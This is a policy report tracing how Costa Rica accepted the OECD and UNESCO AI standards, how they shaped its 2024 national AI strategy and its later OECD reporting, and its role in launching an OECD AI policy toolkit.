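# Costa Rica and the OECD and UNESCO standards on artificial intelligence

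## What Costa Rica agreed to between 2019 and 2021

Costa Rica has accepted two international standards on artificial intelligence (AI). The older one comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly high-income democracies that compare policies and agree on common standards. The other comes from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, which almost every country belongs to. Both set out how governments should promote AI and limit its harms, and neither is legally binding.

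The Ministry of Science, Innovation, Technology and Telecommunications (MICITT) leads Costa Rica's AI policy. According to the OECD, it also heads the country's digital government and led work on the national AI strategy, which appeared in 2024.

Costa Rica signed the OECD's AI Principles in May 2019, joined the OECD in May 2021, and was among the states that adopted UNESCO's AI standard in November 2021. Only the signing of the AI Principles was both a decision Costa Rica made individually and one solely about AI.

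### The signature of May 2019

The OECD's 36 members at the time adopted the AI Principles on 22 May 2019, at the organisation's annual ministerial meeting in Paris. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, which were not members, also signed up that day (OECD, 2019). Costa Rica had been in talks to join the OECD for four years and became a member two years later.

Costa Rica accepted the Principles before it joined the OECD, although many accounts imply that they came with membership. The mistake is easy to make because the OECD's (2024) count of the states that had accepted the Principles by December 2023 names only the eight non-members and groups the 38 members together, by then including Costa Rica. The country had also accepted the OECD's principles on internet policy before joining, in October 2012, according to *Políticas para la economía digital en Costa Rica* (2020),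 an OECD review of the country's digital policy.

The Principles form the core of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). States that have accepted it, members or not, are its "Adherents". The first half holds five principles for everyone who develops, deploys or operates AI:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequalities.
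2. Human rights, democratic values and the rule of law. AI should treat people fairly and without discrimination, and protect their privacy.
3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom it harms should have enough information to challenge its output.
4. Robustness, security and safety, under foreseeable misuse as well as in normal use.
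5. Accountability. Whoever builds or runs a system answers for its proper functioning, according to their role.

The second half contains five recommendations to governments. They should invest in AI research and development, and foster the data, computing power and connectivity that AI needs. They should set policies that let developers test systems under controlled conditions before wider use. They should also train people and support workers whom AI displaces. Finally, they should cooperate internationally, including on technical standards and on indicators for comparing countries.

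Some of the Recommendation's wording is soft. Governments "should consider long-term public investment" in research, and should consider promoting mechanisms such as data trusts for sharing data. It would be hard to show that a government had failed to consider these steps, or that it took them because of the Recommendation.

### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The Recommendation has changed twice since Costa Rica signed it. On 8 November 2023 the OECD Council, the governing body in which every member state has a seat, revised the definition of an AI system. The definition now covers any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce results that can affect the physical world or a virtual one. The examples in the definition are predictions, recommendations, decisions and content. The word "content" makes clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI, which produces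 text or images. The Council also specified that a system's objectives may be implicit as well as explicit, and acknowledged that some systems keep changing after release.

The OECD reports that the European Union has since adopted this definition in its AI Act, and the Council of Europe in its AI convention. If a Costa Rican bill uses the OECD's definition, the wording may therefore have come from the EU rather than directly from the OECD.

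The second revision, of 3 May 2024, was more substantive. People should now be able to override, repair or retire an AI system safely if it risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The Council added passages on misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies and on uses, deliberate or not, outside a system's intended purpose. It also explicitly mentioned environmental sustainability, expanded the provisions on traceability and risk management, and moved them under accountability. Governments undertook to make their rules on AI work together across borders.

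The OECD had already concluded that the 2019 text was still fit for purpose overall, so this update left the ten headings largely in place. Costa Rica was by then a member and had a seat on the Council that adopted both revisions.

### What membership added

When accession talks opened in 2015, the OECD (2015) drew up a roadmap that required Costa Rica to take a position on every OECD legal instrument, including any adopted during the talks. The country could accept an instrument, accept it with a deadline for putting it into practice, accept it with reservations, or reject it. Costa Rica would therefore have had to take a position on the AI Principles eventually, and it did so early by signing them in 2019.

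The OECD's *Agreement on the Terms of Accession of the Republic of Costa Rica* (2020) sets out the final terms. In it, the government accepted all OECD instruments in force when the Council invited Costa Rica to join in May 2020, and listed those on which it had a remark. The list covers subjects from chemical accidents and waste shipments to the registration of tourist guides, but does not include the AI Recommendation. Accession therefore committed Costa Rica a second time, without reservation, to the Recommendation, which it had signed a year before the invitation.

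Costa Rica became the OECD's 38th member on 25 May 2021 (OECD, 2021). Its arrangements for attending certain OECD bodies as a non-member lapsed, and it took part from then on as a member. COMEX, the Costa Rican foreign trade ministry, said membership gave the country access to more than 300 committees and working groups on the same terms as other members, and stressed the chance to help shape global standards. The Digital Policy Committee, which covers AI, set up a Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO) in 2022, where governments exchange experience with the Principles and prepare guidance on them. AIGO also drafted the report that led to the 2024 revision. In July 2024 the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), until then a separate group of governments, merged its work with the OECD's, which brought OECD members such as Costa Rica into that forum.

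Members also undergo peer review, in which officials from other member states examine a government's policies and comment on them. Under the OECD's founding convention, members have a general duty to "furnish the Organisation with the information necessary" for its work, which a non-member does not take on by signing a single Recommendation.

On AI, however, the published terms of accession required nothing of Costa Rica beyond accepting the Recommendation. Twenty-two OECD committees reviewed the country. Under the OECD roadmap, the digital committee had five subjects to examine: the growth of the internet economy, an open internet, access to public-sector information, personal data, and digital security. The OECD secretariat wrote the resulting review in November 2017 but did not publish it until February 2020. Its fourteen sections cover matters such as broadband, spam, cryptography, health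 data and the protection of children online, but none is on AI. This is largely because the sections follow the OECD's digital instruments as they stood in 2017, and the OECD adopted the one on AI eighteen months after the review was written.

The OECD also did not ask Costa Rica to report on AI after accession. The OECD agreement required Costa Rica to send progress reports to six committees, on chemicals, competition, corporate governance, fisheries, the environment and public governance, and to contribute 42,000 euros towards each evaluation. The digital committee is not one of the six. By the time of the OECD's *Resumen del avance de Costa Rica en el proceso de post-adhesión* (2025), only chemicals and financial markets remained open. The OECD could set a deadline, assign a supervising committee and charge for evaluation when it wanted a change in Costa Rican law as part of accession,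 but it did none of these for AI.

### The UNESCO Recommendation

Six months after Costa Rica joined the OECD, UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. According to UNESCO, all 193 member states adopted it by acclamation. No country signed it separately, so Costa Rica adopted it only as one of those members, and there is no Costa Rican act of adherence comparable to the 2019 signature.

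UNESCO's text is longer and broader than the OECD's. It starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Of the ten principles that follow, safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability also appear in the OECD Principles. The other five are proportionality, sustainability, human oversight, public awareness and literacy, and governance that involves many groups in society. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the text uses the phrase "necessity and proportionality", which means that people should use an AI system only where, and only as far as, a legitimate aim requires it.

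UNESCO's members also took positions on particular uses of AI, which the OECD's members largely avoided doing. They agreed that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. Social scoring means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them accordingly. The members also agreed that ultimate responsibility must always lie with a human being, that no state should give an AI system legal personality, and that, as a rule, people should not cede decisions of life and death to AI.

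These provisions are firmly worded, but adopting them is weak evidence that a government intends to follow them. The news agency IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that the states adopting the passage on surveillance included some known to use AI for surveillance.

The longest part of the Recommendation turns the principles into tasks for governments in eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*, by the New Zealand National Commission for UNESCO, describes these areas as how policymakers put the values into action.

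Because the UNESCO and OECD texts overlap, a Costa Rican document that promises transparency, accountability or respect for human rights could draw on either standard, or on neither. A chapter on gender or culture is a better sign of UNESCO's influence, because the OECD has no equivalent. A ban on social scoring is less reliable, because it could also come from the EU's AI Act.

### The readiness assessment

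UNESCO's members foresaw that many of them would lack the laws, skills or infrastructure to apply the text, so they asked the organisation to develop a method for "interested Member States" to assess how prepared they were. UNESCO launched the resulting readiness assessment in December 2022 and set it out in its *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023).

UNESCO's questionnaire is long and has five parts: legal, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technical. An independent consultant or research organisation fills it in, with help from a national team drawn from government, universities, business, civil society and UNESCO. Some questions require figures, such as spending on research, while others require judgement. For example, a country with a national AI strategy has to show whether the strategy has an ethical component, a detailed implementation plan, a budget,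 a body in charge, and provisions for monitoring. A government still drafting a strategy can use these questions as a fairly precise list of what UNESCO would like to find.

UNESCO's assessment ends in a country report and a roadmap of suggested reforms. UNESCO does not rank countries on the results. It adapts each assessment to the country's circumstances and the available budget, so two assessments may differ considerably in depth. For questions about existing policies, UNESCO refers assessors to the OECD's public database, which means that information a government gave the OECD can become evidence in the UNESCO assessment.

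### Legal force and follow-up

The OECD classifies its Recommendations as "not legally binding". They are political commitments, and Adherents expect one another to do their best to implement them. OECD Decisions, by contrast, bind every member that does not abstain. The OECD agreement specifies the rank of new Decisions under Costa Rica's constitution, but not the rank of Recommendations. IPS reported that states apply the UNESCO text on a "voluntary" basis. The OECD Recommendation and the UNESCO text therefore differ little in legal force, but the OECD commitment is somewhat stronger politically, if only because Costa Rica made it individually.

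The two standards differ more in how they are followed up. The OECD Recommendation does not require individual states to report on what they have done. Instead, the Digital Policy Committee must report to the Council within five years of the latest revision, so by May 2029, and at least every ten years after that. The committee relies largely on a survey for its information. The OECD explains that twice a year it invites a national contact point in each country to enter new policies in the database of its AI Policy Observatory, OECD.AI. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The OECD treats the number of entries as a sign of commitment to the Principles, which is a generous reading, since a government can report a policy that it would have adopted anyway.

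UNESCO's constitution requires member states to submit each new recommendation to their competent national authorities, normally within a year, and to report on the action they have taken when the General Conference calls for it. This arrangement is formally stricter than the OECD's, but the OECD asks states for information more often and publishes what it receives country by country. UNESCO's most searching instrument, the readiness assessment, is carried out only for governments that want one.

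A government that did nothing under either text would face no penalty. At the OECD, its page in a public database would contain little, and its officials would have some awkward meetings with those from other member states. It would have even less to explain at UNESCO, because 192 other governments would be in the same position and it would not have signed the text itself.

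## How the two standards entered the national AI strategy, 2022–2024

MICITT published Costa Rica's first national AI policy, the *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial 2024-2027* (ENIA), on 24 October 2024, more than five years after the country signed the OECD Principles. The science minister, Paula Bogantes, told Latin Times that Costa Rica "did not have a national roadmap in this area" when her government took office in 2022. She was crediting her own government, but Costa Rica did not have an earlier AI strategy.

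### How MICITT wrote the strategy

Work on the strategy began in the second half of 2022, when the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), not the OECD or UNESCO, helped MICITT study the country's strengths and weaknesses in AI. According to a draft of the strategy dated 12 March 2024, people from government and business then checked the results in two workshops. The IDB's procurement records include a consultancy to make this assessment and identify priorities for the strategy. The IDB also sought a consultancy on a guiding framework for the ethical use of AI.

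UNESCO became involved in early 2023, when it signed a letter of commitment with MICITT. They committed to developing a national AI policy under the UNESCO Recommendation, holding workshops and identifying AI projects, according to The Tico Times' *In Central America, Costa Rica will be the first country to implement* (2023). Bogantes also said she was committed to joining a network of the first countries to apply the Recommendation. CAF, a Latin American development bank, supported the plan, and the IDB sent representatives to the signing. Centroamérica360 reported the same plan, and neither outlet mentioned the OECD.

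MICITT was to present the strategy in August 2023, which would have made Costa Rica the first country in Central America to have one. MICITT presented it fourteen months late. The bibliography of the March 2024 draft includes web pages that MICITT consulted on 13 August 2023 and a UNESCO article from that September, so its staff were still collecting material when the strategy was due. The draft contains no explanation for the delay.

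At workshops in late January and early February 2024, about a hundred people from government, business, universities, civil society and international organisations reviewed the text. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, and the Inter-American Institute for Cooperation on Agriculture supported the workshops. Participants wanted flexible rules, a stronger data protection agency, and clear, realistic action lines. MICITT then issued the March draft and planned a public consultation.

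The published strategy differs a good deal from that draft. Its cover carries an internal version date of 23 August 2024, so MICITT probably did most of the rewriting in the five months after March. The OECD revised its Recommendation during that period, on 3 May, so some of the borrowing can be dated quite closely.

### Whether UNESCO assessed Costa Rica's readiness

UNESCO does not appear to have published a readiness assessment of Costa Rica, and it is unclear whether it completed one. The main evidence that it did comes from Pablo Salazar Canelos, the UN's resident coordinator in the country, who wrote in *What AI Could Mean for Learning, Farming, Healthcare and Jobs* (July 2026) that the UN had supported "assessments of Costa Rica's AI readiness, which informed the national AI strategy". He did not attribute them to UNESCO, date them or give any findings.

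He may have been thinking of another assessment, made with AILA, a UN Development Programme (UNDP) tool for assessing a country's AI landscape. Salazar and Bogantes listed AILA among the UN's contributions in a 2026 presentation, but UNDP and MICITT used it to assess Costa Rica in 2026, too late to inform the 2024 strategy. He could also have meant less formal advice that UNESCO gave under the 2023 letter.

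MICITT's own documents do not settle the matter. The ministry based the draft's analysis of the country on the IDB study. For the corresponding chapter of the final strategy, it relied on sources including the Latin American AI Index, studies by Microsoft and a University of Costa Rica survey. It did not cite a UNESCO assessment in either place, and the press reports of the 2023 letter did not mention a plan for one.

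UNESCO's assessments are better documented elsewhere in the region. UNESCO worked on Chile's for a year with the government and a consultancy, and published the report. El Salvador's report was also presented publicly, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. Índice Latam's *RAM Methodology* reported that 14 Latin American countries were applying the method, and Costa Rica could be one of them. If a year is typical, UNESCO could not have finished an assessment of Costa Rica between the letter and the August 2023 deadline, but it could have finished one before October 2024. Salazar Canelos's remark is reasonable evidence that UN bodies advised MICITT, but weak evidence that UNESCO completed an assessment.

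### The two versions compared

The ENIA has seven guiding principles: peace and human dignity; human oversight; transparency and explainability; equity and non-discrimination; accountability; sustainability and well-being; and security, cybersecurity and information protection. MICITT added five cross-cutting principles, on gender, inclusion, data and intellectual property, research, and education. The March draft had six principles in all: human dignity, equality, human oversight, transparency and access to information, confidentiality, and intellectual property.

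MICITT introduced the final list by acknowledging Costa Rica's commitments, "particularly" the UNESCO Recommendation and the OECD AI Principles. In the introduction to the draft, it had singled out only UNESCO's text, although it referred to the OECD elsewhere. The table gives the closest source for the passages that are easiest to trace.

| Passage in the ENIA | Closest source | In the March 2024 draft? |
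|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | OECD (2023 wording), credited | No, a regional definition instead |
| Four lifecycle phases | OECD, credited, but not its current list | No |
| Transparency (principle 3) | OECD, not credited | A different text, based on Costa Rican law |
| Safe deactivation (principle 7) | OECD (May 2024 wording), not credited | No |
| Human oversight (principle 2) | UNESCO, credited only in the draft | Yes |
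| Sustainability (principle 6) | OECD and UNESCO, not credited | No |
| Four risk levels | EU AI Act, credited | No |
| Peace (principle 1) | Costa Rica's pacifism, perhaps also UNESCO | No |

### What MICITT took from the OECD

In the final strategy, MICITT officially adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system, quoting it in full and naming its source. This replaced the definition MICITT had still been using in March, four months after the OECD published its revised version. The earlier definition was adapted from a 2021 report by Red GEALC, a network of Latin American digital-government agencies, and described AI as a set of technologies that let machines imitate human intelligence.

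MICITT also credited the OECD for its four-phase model of an AI system's lifecycle: design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring. The current OECD text has seven phases, including separate ones for collecting data and for retiring a system. The sentences after the list, on repeating phases and withdrawing a system from use, are almost identical in both documents. MICITT probably copied the model from an older version of the OECD text.

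MICITT's clearest uncredited borrowing is in Principle 7, on security. The OECD calls for mechanisms that let people have AI systems "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely" if they risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour. MICITT called for mechanisms to supervise a system, intervene and, where necessary, safely deactivate it if its behaviour is unwanted or potentially harmful. It added that people should be able to repair or withdraw such systems safely, to prevent "undue harm".

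The surrounding text makes coincidence unlikely. Just before this passage, both documents require systems to work properly under normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions. Just after it, both address the integrity of information. MICITT seems to have misread the OECD text on this point, since it wrote about secure, privacy-respecting access to data, while the OECD was concerned with misinformation.

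None of this is in the March draft, which has no principle on security and nothing on switching systems off. This is consistent with MICITT having borrowed it from the OECD's May revision. But elsewhere in the strategy, MICITT described the OECD Recommendation as "updated in 2023" and did not mention the 2024 revision. It may have taken the new wording from another OECD document, or left the date uncorrected.

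MICITT also rewrote its transparency principle to follow the OECD's. The draft version dealt mainly with the openness of public administration and cited a ruling on state secrecy by Costa Rica's constitutional court. The final version covered the same points as the OECD, in the same order: a system's capabilities and limits, people's awareness that they are dealing with AI, the data and processes behind a decision, and the chance to challenge the result. It went further than the OECD by giving people the prerogative to decide that AI should not affect them.

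The chapter on "human-centered AI" draws less on the OECD than its opening suggests. MICITT wrote that the OECD's recommendations inspired the approach, but it also cited the European Commission twice in the same few paragraphs. In the English version, it quoted a phrase about "inclusive prosperity" as the OECD's, but the phrase is not in the current Recommendation. Much of the chapter is about women, children, older adults and people with disabilities, and for its discussion of these groups MICITT relied mostly on academic studies and UNESCO publications.

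### What MICITT took from UNESCO

UNESCO's influence is older and already appears in the March draft, where MICITT cited the UNESCO Recommendation for the rule that people must not assign critical decisions to AI, especially those of life and death. Principle 2 of the final strategy keeps the rule without the citation, and says that people can never "fully" delegate such decisions. "Never" is stricter than UNESCO's "as a rule", but "fully" would allow a system to make most of a decision if a person approves it. In one of MICITT's own examples of this, a medical professional must review and approve an AI-assisted diagnosis before the patient hears of it.

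Principle 2 also requires that ethical and legal responsibility for a system be attributable to a person or legal entity at any stage of its lifecycle. This agrees with UNESCO's text, which opposes legal personality for AI systems. The OECD's accountability principle is similar but has no such rule. UNESCO is the more likely source, especially since MICITT had cited it for the same principle in March.

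Principle 6, on sustainability, is harder to trace to one standard. MICITT asked everyone involved with an AI system to keep evaluating its effects on society, animal life and the environment, and to avoid uses that harm wildlife. It also mentioned biodiversity and habitat restoration. This emphasis is closer to UNESCO's value of a flourishing environment than to the OECD text, which refers only briefly to natural environments and environmental sustainability and does not mention animals. But MICITT also wrote of inclusive growth, human creativity and stronger human capacities, which all have close equivalents in the OECD's first principle. MICITT seems to have combined the two standards, and perhaps added a concern of its own, since it presented sustainability as a Costa Rican tradition.

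UNESCO's influence is clearer in the strategy's material on gender. MICITT made gender a cross-cutting principle, proposed gender audits of algorithms and cited UNESCO on biased automated decisions. The OECD standard mentions gender only once, in a list of inequalities that AI should help to reduce.

### The EU's risk levels and Costa Rica's pacifism

The part of the ENIA that most resembles regulation, its division of AI systems into four levels of risk, was not modelled on either standard. MICITT wrote that it had based the levels on the EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, three weeks before the date on the strategy's cover. It noted that the OECD Principles contain no such classification. In the March draft, it had only listed types of risk, such as misuse of personal data and disruption of the labour market.

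- **Unacceptable risk:** systems that Costa Rica should prohibit, such as social scoring and mass facial recognition for surveillance.
- **High risk:** systems with a significant effect on people's lives, for instance in health, education or justice. They need an impact assessment before use, human oversight and outside audits.
- **Medium risk:** systems that could affect fairness if managed badly, such as recommendation systems on digital platforms and AI tools for public administration. They need transparency and periodic reviews.
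- **Low risk:** systems such as spam filters, which need only basic safeguards and monitoring.

UNESCO's members had also opposed social scoring and mass surveillance in their Recommendation, but MICITT credited its scheme to the EU, which is therefore the more likely immediate source for the first level. MICITT renamed the EU's "limited" and "minimal" levels "medium" and "low", and left the scheme to be put into effect through the ENIA's action plan and a government code on digital technologies.

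MICITT also said that the United States, the OECD and the Hiroshima AI Process inspired its wider approach to risk. The G7 countries began the Hiroshima process in 2023, and it produced guidance for developers of advanced AI. Costa Rica belongs to the group of countries that support the process.

Of the ENIA's principles, peace draws the most on Costa Rica's own history. The country abolished its army in 1948, and MICITT presented the principle as an expression of its "pacifist identity". MICITT wrote only of "discouraging" the use and development of AI for military purposes, though some summaries of the ENIA describe the principle as a ban on military AI. The only related prohibition is in the risk chapter, which lists "unauthorized weaponry" as an example of unacceptable risk. That wording implies the state could authorise some weapons.

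UNESCO may have had some influence on the peace principle, because its values include peaceful societies and the OECD Recommendation does not mention peace. However, MICITT had cited that value in the March draft to support access to information. It linked the peace principle to the UN's sustainable development goal on peaceful and inclusive societies.

### How much the two standards explain

There is strong evidence that the two standards influenced the strategy's wording. MICITT acknowledged both, adopted one OECD definition outright and followed other OECD passages closely. It also thanked both organisations in the strategy, but this proves little about their part in the work, because the acknowledgements cover 25 bodies, six of them MICITT's own departments, and do not explain what each contributed. The 2023 letter is separate evidence of UNESCO's role, whereas the evidence for the OECD's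 role is largely the text itself.

The evidence is weaker for the more general principles. In the draft, MICITT matched five of its six principles to UNESCO's text, and four of those to the OECD's as well. But it mostly wrote that they "align" with the standards, which means only that they agree. It also, oddly, paired confidentiality with the OECD's principle on transparency, although the OECD deals with privacy under human rights. Officials seem to have listed their principles first and then looked for international support.

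Costa Rican law was an obvious source for that list. MICITT wrote in the draft that its principles were not created specifically for AI, and an annex traced them to the constitution, national laws and international treaties, most of them on human rights. The annex includes neither AI standard. Costa Rica could have drawn dignity, equality and transparency from these sources without having signed anything on AI.

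MICITT also received advice through the IDB's consultancies and reviewed AI strategies from around the world and a Vatican handbook on technology ethics. The strategy's bibliography includes the Spanish and Chilean AI policies. Spain and Chile had accepted the OECD Principles too, so some OECD ideas may have reached Costa Rica through their documents.

There is even less reason to think that the standards led Costa Rica to write a strategy. Colombia and Brazil signed the OECD Principles on the same day as Costa Rica. Colombia adopted its first AI policy in November 2019, so soon afterwards that its government had probably begun the work before signing. Brazil published its strategy in April 2021 and Costa Rica in October 2024, so signing evidently did not determine when a country would act. The change of government in 2022 and the IDB study later that year more likely got the Costa Rican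 strategy under way. UNESCO's letter added a public deadline, which MICITT then missed.

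## Reporting to the OECD and work on its AI toolkit, 2025–2026

In June 2025, as chair of the OECD's annual ministerial meeting, Costa Rica proposed a toolkit to help governments apply the AI Principles. In July it added the ENIA to the OECD.AI database, eight and a half months after MICITT published the strategy.

### How OECD.AI works

Once a national contact point has added a policy, an OECD analyst updates the entry. Each entry has fields for the policy's type, status and starting year, whether it is binding, which sectors it targets and which of the OECD AI Principles it relates to. The database now covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations.

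A tag in OECD.AI's field for the Principles means only that somebody saw a connection between a policy and a principle. The tags do not record how governments carry out the Recommendation, although the field makes it look as if they do.

OECD.AI shows when an analyst last updated an entry, but not what the analyst checked. The analyst finished the ENIA entry a day after the contact point added it, which left little time to compare the answers with other documents. The text still reads like a government's own, with its praise for Costa Rica as "a leader in responsible technological progress". The entries are therefore better evidence of what Costa Rica reported than of what it did.

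### The ENIA entry of July 2025

These are the main answers in the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2025), the database entry for the ENIA:

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Body responsible for developing and implementing the strategy | MICITT |
| Action plan | Under construction |
| Budget information | Not available |
| Consultation | Experts, stakeholders and the public |
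| Coordination within government | Formal mechanisms of MICITT and the planning ministry |
| Monitoring mechanism | Yes |
| Evaluated | Yes |
| Evaluation results public | No |

The database entry, last updated on 10 July 2025, describes the action plan as "under construction", which is misleading because a reader would conclude that Costa Rica had no plan at all. MICITT's *Plan de Acción Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Costa Rica 2024–2027* (2025) already existed in a version dated March. The description was defensible in July because that version was incomplete, and MICITT was still formalising who would be responsible for several programmes, including one to give 7,000 families AI tools for tracing cattle. In August MICITT produced a longer version, which assigned the cattle programme to INDER, the rural development institute, and added commitments from bodies such as the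 state insurer, the electricity company and the tourism institute.

The answer on the budget matches the plans, whose tables have columns for indicators, baselines, targets, responsible bodies and partners, but none for costs. The ENIA would therefore also fall short on its budget in a UNESCO readiness assessment.

According to the entry, monitoring relies on periodic reviews and on commitment agreements with each participating institution. Under the August version of the action plan, in 2026 MICITT was to design a way to measure compliance with ethical and technical standards and assess ten institutions, followed by ten more in 2027. The data protection agency was to issue a guide for AI projects in 2026.

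Other targets are less useful. The finance ministry committed to attending 90 activities a year on drafting an ethical framework, which may be an error for 90 per cent. The target for new business partnerships is "to be defined". Many indicators count documents, courses or people trained, so an institution could meet them without making any AI system safer or fairer.

The answer on evaluation is the strangest, because the strategy was less than nine months old, its action plan was still being developed, and it had few results to evaluate. The contact point may have meant a review of the strategy's text or may have misread the question, but outsiders cannot tell because the evaluation's results have not been published.

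### What MICITT has reported about results

The ENIA called for an annual report and periodic evaluations. *Informe Final de Gestión de la Dirección de Investigación, Desarrollo e Innovación* (Ávalos Elizondo, 2026) gives a detailed account of the strategy's results. Marlon Ávalos Elizondo ran the MICITT directorate in charge of the ENIA, so he was reporting on his own work. Costa Rican rules required him to file the report when he left. It covers everything the directorate did, from innovation grants to debt recovery, and is not the annual report the ENIA called for.

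Ávalos credited the ENIA with more than a hundred actions in public institutions and with AI training for over 5,000 people. The training figure probably includes many people who do not work in Costa Rica, because one of the programmes included in it, run with the IDB, trained about 2,000 public officials from across Latin America and the Caribbean.

Progress on the regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing AI systems under supervision before wider use, is also hard to judge. MICITT's action plans set 2025 as the deadline for designing the sandbox's management model. In April 2026 Ávalos wrote in one passage that the design had begun, and in another that MICITT had designed the sandbox and the project was under way. The project had started with a workshop for more than 40 public, private and academic participants. He advised his successor to prioritize putting the sandbox into operation, so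 it was evidently not yet testing systems routinely.

His report also gives some reason to doubt the monitoring described to the OECD. He cited a 2025 self-assessment of MICITT's internal controls that found uneven checking in follow-up work. That assessment was not specifically about the ENIA, but MICITT also has to track the strategy's targets.

The sandbox is one of the clearer links between the action plan and the OECD Recommendation, which calls for such testing, though the EU's AI Act also provides for sandboxes. MICITT tied the work to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals in the action plans' headings, rather than to OECD principles or UNESCO policy areas. A course that MICITT and the foreign trade ministry gave to 20 companies shows OECD influence more directly, since it covered the OECD's due diligence guidance for responsible AI.

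### The other entries and the AI bills

Costa Rica's other entries in OECD.AI include three AI bills, a national code of digital technologies, a digital transformation strategy, a guideline on accessible government websites, and two programmes, Agroboost and LINC. In the OECD's listing, the strategy's description appears twice beside the *Código Nacional de Tecnologías Digitales*. The website guideline has little obvious connection with AI.

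Agroboost helps farmers use AI and connected devices. It reached 87 farms and other producers in 2025, and OECD officials visited Costa Rica to study it. LINC is a network of community laboratories where people can learn to use equipment such as 3D printers and drones, and get some basic training in AI. It had 26 laboratories by early 2026. According to Ávalos, the network grew out of public computer centres that the government had started in 2006, thirteen years before the OECD adopted its Principles.

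The contact point added bills 23.771 and 24.484 to the database on 30 April 2026, eight days before a new government took office. Bill 24.484 was already 20 months old, so the database is a poor way to follow legislation.

Bill 23.771 would create an AI regulator, the Autoridad Reguladora de Inteligencia Artificial (ARIA), and require AI systems to be registered and supervised. Its five principles are equity, responsibility, transparency, privacy and safety. According to the OECD's *Law on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Costa Rica (23771)* (2026), the bill's drafters used ChatGPT. The origin of the principles is therefore almost impossible to trace, because a chatbot could have produced such a list from any number of AI ethics documents.

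Bill 24.484 dates from August 2024 and covers both the public and private sectors. It would require transparency and oversight according to risk, and would ban subliminal manipulation and the unauthorised use of people's data or likeness. Its focus on risk and ban on subliminal manipulation resemble the EU's AI Act more than either of the standards Costa Rica accepted. In May 2026 the OECD's *Law for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems (24484)* (2026) listed the bill as "proposed or under development".

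The third bill, from October 2023, combines rules on governance and risk management with human rights safeguards. The OECD describes all three as bills rather than laws in force. Its entries do not cover any action the Legislative Assembly may have taken on the bills after mid-May 2026.

### Reports to UNESCO

Costa Rica's documented work with UNESCO since the ENIA consists of joint projects rather than reports on how it has applied the UNESCO Recommendation. The largest is an online course on AI in government by UNESCO and Oxford's Saïd Business School. In a 2026 presentation, Bogantes Zamora and Salazar said that more than 1,000 people had enrolled and that Costa Rica ranked first in the world for participation in the Spanish version. Ávalos later said that over 1,500 people had been trained. The UN system also supported a national dialogue on AI ethics in November 2025.

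These projects may well have spread UNESCO's ideas among officials, but they provide no basis for comparing Costa Rican policy with the text adopted in 2021. Costa Rica may have sent UNESCO a report under the general reporting duty in UNESCO's constitution, but none appears in the accounts of their joint work.

### How Costa Rica started the OECD toolkit

Costa Rica has been more prominent in helping other governments apply the OECD Principles than in reporting on its own use of them. The idea for the toolkit developed after the GPAI merger of July 2024, and MICITT and the foreign trade ministry led the work for Costa Rica.

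Ávalos explained the reasons at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN conference, on 25 June 2025. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI an OECD Toolkit* (2025) contains a transcript. He called the work necessary because AI was reaching every country but the capacity to adopt it responsibly was unevenly spread, and urgent because the benefits were quickly concentrating in advanced economies, especially those with the infrastructure and computing power. He also saw an opportunity for developing countries to turn principles into practical abilities. He spoke online and lost his connection just as he started, which he called a challenge that developing countries face every day.

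His main argument was that Costa Rica had lacked some of the knowledge it needed to write the ENIA, even though it was politically stable, technically skilled and well connected internationally, so other countries would surely have the same trouble. This is plausible, given that MICITT finished the strategy fourteen months late. Costa Rica also had a diplomatic reason to propose something in 2025, because it was chairing the ministerial meeting. Ávalos later called the toolkit one of the meeting's main results. Lucia Rossi, an OECD economist who spoke at the same session, confirmed that Costa Rica had initiated the project.

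Ávalos also told the forum that the ENIA drew on both standards and many other texts, saying "we take the best parts of a lot of instruments". In his report of April 2026, he wrote that the ENIA followed international standards, "in particular" the OECD AI Principles, and did not mention UNESCO's text in that passage. His earlier account fits the strategy better than the one in the report, where he counted the OECD toolkit among his main achievements.

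### From proposal to pilot

Rossi described a plan for a two-part online tool. In the first part, a government would assess its own AI governance to find weak areas and set priorities. In the second, the tool would suggest policies from countries in similar circumstances, drawing on the OECD.AI database. An OECD planning document went further, describing the first part as a way for countries to evaluate their alignment with the Principles. Bogantes likewise told Latin Times that the tool would give "a clear assessment of each country's progress". She added that Costa Rica had championed making it available to countries outside the OECD.

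The OECD planned to hold the first regional workshop in Thailand, with South-East Asian governments and support from Japan. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, workshops took place between August 2025 and March 2026 in Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. One of them was in Costa Rica. Workshop participants reviewed the policy options and tried out prototypes. Delegates to the OECD and GPAI also sent written comments in November and December 2025.

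The project raised more than 500,000 euros. Ávalos sometimes said the money came from eight countries and the EU, but he listed the funders as six countries (Japan, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Slovakia and Costa Rica), the EU and the French Development Agency. He did not say how much Costa Rica contributed.

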